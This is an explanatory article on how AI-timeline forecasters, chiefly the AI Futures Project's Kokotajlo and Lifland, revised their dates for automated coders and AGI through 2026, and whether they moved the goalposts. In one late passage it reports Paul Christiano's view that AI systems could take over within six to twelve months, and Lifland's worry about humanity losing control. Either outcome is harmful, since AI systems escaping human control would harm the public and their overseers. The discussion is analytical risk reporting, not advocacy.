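A median date behaves differently from a probability. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, the median date stays the same number of years away. At 16% a year, it stays about four years away, because the chance of AGI not arriving within four years is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. The table shows the forecasts of someone who holds this view from the start of 2027 and never sees AGI arrive.

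| Start of | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | End of 2030 | 50% |
| 2028 | End of 2031 | 41% |
| 2029 | End of 2032 | 29% |
| 2030 | End of 2033 | 16% |

At the start of 2027 this forecaster is 84% sure that she will have to postpone her median within a year. This is consistent with the rule about averages, which applies to the last column. She sees a 16% chance that AGI arrives in 2027, which would raise her probability to 100%, and an 84% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 41%. The weighted average is 50%, where she started.

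Readers can check whether a forecaster's median date moved later only because time passed or because the forecast itself changed. If a forecaster assigns an event the same chance each year, the median moves one year later for each year that passes without it. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to December 2030, a delay of about three and a half years. Most of that delay must have had another cause, and he owed readers an explanation.

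Readers can also check whether the forecaster has lowered the probability for the original date. Someone who says every January that AGI is 90% likely within two years implies a chance of about 68% a year. The chance of three years without AGI would then be 3%, so by the fourth January this person should have admitted that the 90% was wrong.

The clearest sign that a forecaster has moved the goalposts is a change in what counts as the predicted event. The forecaster might announce after a missed deadline that AGI has arrived in a weaker sense, or start giving dates for an easier milestone without mentioning the harder one. Adopting a better milestone is fine as long as the forecaster also gives a new date for the old one.

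### The medians up to January 2026

The AI Futures Project's history includes Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI going back to 2018 and 2021.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Reason or source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance of human-level machines by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A 50% chance of passing the "point of no return" by then |
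| August 2021 | 2029 | His median when he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Around the time he joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | The gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt after a conversation |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in AI 2027 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | No separate reason given |

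| Date | Lifland's median | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Similar to Karnofsky's view, with short timelines discounted as biased |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the timelines model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
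| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from the two published versions of the model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, with his own adjustments |

The early entries for Kokotajlo are much less reliable than those from 2021 onwards, most of which quote something Kokotajlo wrote at the time. Lifland, who compiled the history, worked out the first two from probabilities for 2040. The November 2020 entry is about when it will be too late to change course, not when AI will match experts, and this difference could explain part of the twenty-year jump that year.

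Lifland is unusually candid about why he revised his dates. He says twice that he has forgotten exactly why he changed his mind, and he thinks being around people with short timelines influenced him in mid-2024. That isn't much of a reason, though those people may have passed on good arguments. Most forecasters would have given a more respectable reason instead, which would have made the record less useful.

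By January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast date was later than at any time since 2020, while Lifland's was still 25 years earlier than in 2021. A reader who started with AI 2027 would conclude that its authors were retreating from their predictions, but one who started with Lifland's 2021 forecast would conclude that the team's sceptic had spent years moving towards earlier dates.

### The critique that led to corrections

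Lifland's revision in July 2025 followed *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, posted that June by a pseudonymous physicist who had checked both the code and the write-up of the model behind AI 2027's dates. The physicist mainly criticized the assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the one before, which made the forecast almost independent of the measurements meant to support it. The physicist considered the arguments for such a curve weak and thought it fitted past data badly. In some places, the code didn't do what the write-up described.

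The team had promoted the forecast with a graph of an accelerating curve running through METR's data, and many people took the curve for the model's output. The most embarrassing of the critic's findings was that the published model didn't produce that curve.

Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland conceded several mistakes and communication problems. He accepted that people had reasonably thought the graph represented the model more closely than it did, and the team paid the critic a $500 bounty. He rejected the critic's broader conclusions. He still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, that the model was the best available forecast of its kind, and that publishing it with so little polish had been reasonable. At first he thought the corrections wouldn't change his overall median much, but he later added that they might. His median moved from 2031 to 2033,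 which he attributed both to the corrections and to evidence that AI could slow programmers down.

The critic also objected to people basing life decisions on the model, and this part of the dispute is harder to settle. Someone who has to choose a career can't wait for a good model, and ignoring AI 2027 also involves a guess about when AGI will arrive. But the critic had a point that a reader might trust a simulation more than the hunches it was made from, especially if it comes with a misleading graph.

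In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later. The date moved largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. Less than a year later, they were surprised that this early speed-up was larger than they expected.

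### April 2026

Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also came forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed four main reasons:

1. They switched to METR's improved set of tests.
2. They added results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
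3. They shortened their estimates of how long AI's time horizon currently takes to double, from 5.5 months to four for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland.
4. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Unlike the other reasons, which are about the speed of progress, the last is about how far AI still had to go. Kokotajlo decided that AI was closer to the automated coder than he had thought, though its definition stayed the same. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. If growth is a plain exponential, roughly a third of his move therefore came from his impression of a single model. That impression may well have been right, but a reader who trusts the METR data and not Kokotajlo's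 instincts should have moved their date less than he did.

The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated AI research was coming soon. They pointed out that if nobody at those companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. The fact that some did expect one therefore has to be slight evidence for it.

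Old forecasts can circulate long after forecasters revise them. In August 2026, AXRP released an interview with Lifland that gave his median for the automated coder as 2032, although he had published a median earlier than 2032 in April.

### August 2026

By mid-August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Brendan Halstead, a colleague publishing his own forecast for the first time, chose January 2029. Lifland and colleagues said their timelines were only slightly shorter, but they had changed their forecasting method.

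Their original method extended METR's time horizons until they reached the length an automated coder would need. Nobody knew what that length was, or whether any finite length would be enough. So they added a method that starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. They take the gain over normal speed, which is the speed-up minus one, and assume that it doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace the engineers. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20x at the point where AI could replace the engineers. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

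Changing only the starting speed-up gives these dates.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | April 2030 |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research work in general | August 2028 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median estimate | May 2028 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 | September 2027 |

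The gain in the bottom row is 75 times the gain in the top row, but the dates are only about two and a half years apart. The doubling time affects the date more. Kokotajlo would have got November 2027 if he had used the doubling time of three and a half months that the staff surveys implied after an adjustment for one unusually strong model. A doubling time of ten months would give early 2030. He chose five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly than the surveys showed.

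A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. He shouldn't have gained much confidence, since he had guessed the important inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried to choose their numbers without looking at the results, but Lifland looked at the output of the simple speed-up model first.

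Lifland and Halstead both deliberately departed from the model's forecasts. Halstead lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, because 70% felt too confident. Lifland allowed extra time for unknown mistakes, as he had in 2025, when the old model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than December 2028. By November he had a new forecast that, if correct, would mean both dates were too late.

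### November 2026

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published a post subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The forecasters' medians for a superhuman AI researcher now fell between May and November 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a message that Mowshowitz quotes.

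Most of the change came from METR's investigation of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The measured pace was 1.9x, so if AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 90%, it adds 72%, which gives about 1.7x.

The forecasters then tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
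|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point of capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
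| Keep only the simulations that match METR's 1.7x for November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, and people are still better at this than AI. The straight-line extension assumes that AI's taste keeps improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration from automation. Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips.

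For the last method, the forecasters used the team's model to produce thousands of possible futures, each with different assumptions, and discarded those in which AI wasn't speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. Half of the remaining futures have a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, that date moved later, because growth was slower in the futures that matched both figures.

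Elimination is a sensible use of new evidence if the original model was sound. But this model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. If it was missing something about how AI research works, the surviving futures may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to what comes next. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach a strong conclusion, so they were relying partly on a model they knew had failed.

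The six methods also share much of their evidence. Several start from measurements or surveys at Anthropic, so if its staff overestimate their productivity or its benchmark scores overstate what AI can do, several dates will be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between six independent forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also disputes that such measurements show what AI can do in real work.

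### How good the evidence from Anthropic is

METR's four investigators had better access to a leading AI company than almost any outsider has had, including data on models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic produced its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The data on unreleased models makes that argument very hard to defend.

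The investigators saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part a sceptic would most want to read. McCandlish said in ETV Bharat that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

METR's range of estimates is wide enough that Greenblatt may have no unexpected speedup to explain. At the bottom of the range, the overall pace of progress is 1.3x. If AI were responsible for 80% of that acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by only about 1.24x, which is no more than Greenblatt had expected for the year.

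Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. Outsiders can check the modelling, but not most of the evidence METR found most informative. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complains that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

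This makes the November revision less complete than Kokotajlo's in February 2025. The forecasters gave old and new figures and named their evidence, but readers have to take the most important part of that evidence on trust. The title is also a problem, because someone who sees only "Will Happen in 2027 After All" will remember a much firmer claim than the post's forecasts, which are probabilities and assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

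### Mowshowitz and Christiano

Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but that some people are going too far. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, and worries about people who expect full superintelligence that year. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed AI down.

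His sharper complaint is that many of these people should have shortened their timelines months earlier. AI companies had been saying that AI was accelerating their work, and he asks what anyone expected METR to find inside Anthropic. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its document about Opus 5.5. If people could have predicted that the report would shorten their timelines, then by the rule about averages they should already have shortened them.

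Kokotajlo's record gives the complaint some support. His medians for AGI moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and earlier in all three updates since. Those eleven moves include only two changes of direction. If each move were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer changes would happen only about 5% of the time. Someone who takes in news too slowly would produce long runs like these, because they would need several revisions to catch up.

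The evidence is thin, though. One early entry is for a different milestone, two of the late 2025 moves may be the same opinion stated more precisely, and a median can drift later by itself. Lifland's medians also move in long runs in one direction, but he and Kokotajlo talk to each other, so his record hardly counts as a second case.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, went further than the AI Futures Project. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano gave three days of talks after METR's report and told Patel that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He wants companies to pause until their security and their methods for controlling AI are much better. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government.

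It also describes these dates as outliers. Even most people who fear extreme risks from AI think those risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Christiano's "reasonable chance" is as vague as the CIA's "serious possibility".

Lifland's dates for AI researchers are based on a definition, but he gave no clear test when he said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

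### Whether the milestones moved

The AI Futures Project has changed the milestone it emphasizes twice, which is a good reason to suspect that its dates aren't comparable. In 2025 the milestone was the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined this as an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best programmer, and that the company could run with 5% of its computing power at 30 copies for each human researcher. The emphasis moved to the automated coder in December 2025 and to the superhuman AI researcher in November 2026.

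The new model forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, which Lifland and colleagues say is a slightly easier target than the old model's superhuman coder. That change alone should have made the dates a little earlier, but they became much later. Subtracting the old date from the new one therefore underestimates how far the forecast slipped.

The change of milestone in November 2026 had the opposite effect, making the revision look smaller than it was. A superhuman AI researcher has to be able to code as well as choose experiments, so it can't arrive before the superhuman coder. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027. By November 2026, he and his colleagues thought the superhuman AI researcher, the harder milestone, would probably arrive by about the same date.

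The original scenario and its supplement implied a superhuman AI researcher in about July 2027. The new medians fall on both sides of that date, so "2027 after all" is a reasonable description of the forecasters' revised views.

In November the forecasters moved to harder milestones, whereas someone trying to disguise a failed forecast would have moved to easier ones as deadlines approached. They have also kept publishing dates for the same version of AGI throughout. Their biggest fault is that a reader needs three definitions and several posts to work this out. A single table at the top of every post, with a row for each milestone and a column for each update, would have fixed that.

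### Other forecasters who changed their dates, or didn't

In one of the largest documented revisions, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). One of her reasons was that she now had a somewhat lower bar for what would count, so part of the change came from changing the milestone. Because she disclosed this, readers could discount that part of the revision.

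By November 2026, Cotra was writing about much shorter periods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This isn't a new median forecast, because the extrapolation leaves out anything that might interrupt the trend. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

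FutureSearch, which helped produce the AI 2027 timelines forecast, never agreed with the scenario's dates. Its forecasters thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long as their co-authors expected, according to their article on Longterm Wiki. In October 2025 they asked whether events were proving them right. They cited an interview in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the obstacle for AI agents was "actually making it work" and put AGI about a decade away.

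Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that AI was refactoring the programming profession and compared the change to a magnitude 9 earthquake. He was describing what AI had already done to programming and didn't give a new date for AGI, so this wasn't a revised forecast. He could be astonished by coding agents and still expect the rest to take ten years.

According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, concluded early in 2026 that AI was in a slump, then reversed himself about two months later and said he had been wrong. He attributed the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which had persuaded many programmers that AI agents were now good at their jobs. His admission was prompt, but he had given no earlier median forecast to compare with a new one, so listeners could not tell how much his view had changed.

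Wiblin also warned about the methods that had changed his mind. He calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the output of the entire world economy by early 2028. That can't happen, so the growth has to slow at some point, and the trends that Lifland and colleagues extended in November may slow too.

Elon Musk has also changed his dates, though he rarely presents this as a change. He told the *New York Times* in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. Much later, he predicted superintelligence in 2025 or else "next year for sure". A prediction that stays a year or so away can be reasonable, since someone who thinks there is a 50% chance each year should expect two misses in a row a quarter of the time. But "for sure" doesn't allow for any misses. Musk hasn't explained what he learned from the earlier dates, so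 readers have little basis for judging his new ones.

Aschenbrenner doesn't appear to have published a revised date since 2024, when he called AGI by 2027 plausible. He may have had no reason to revise it. Because he never gave a probability, he would have trouble showing that his confidence in that date had risen or fallen.
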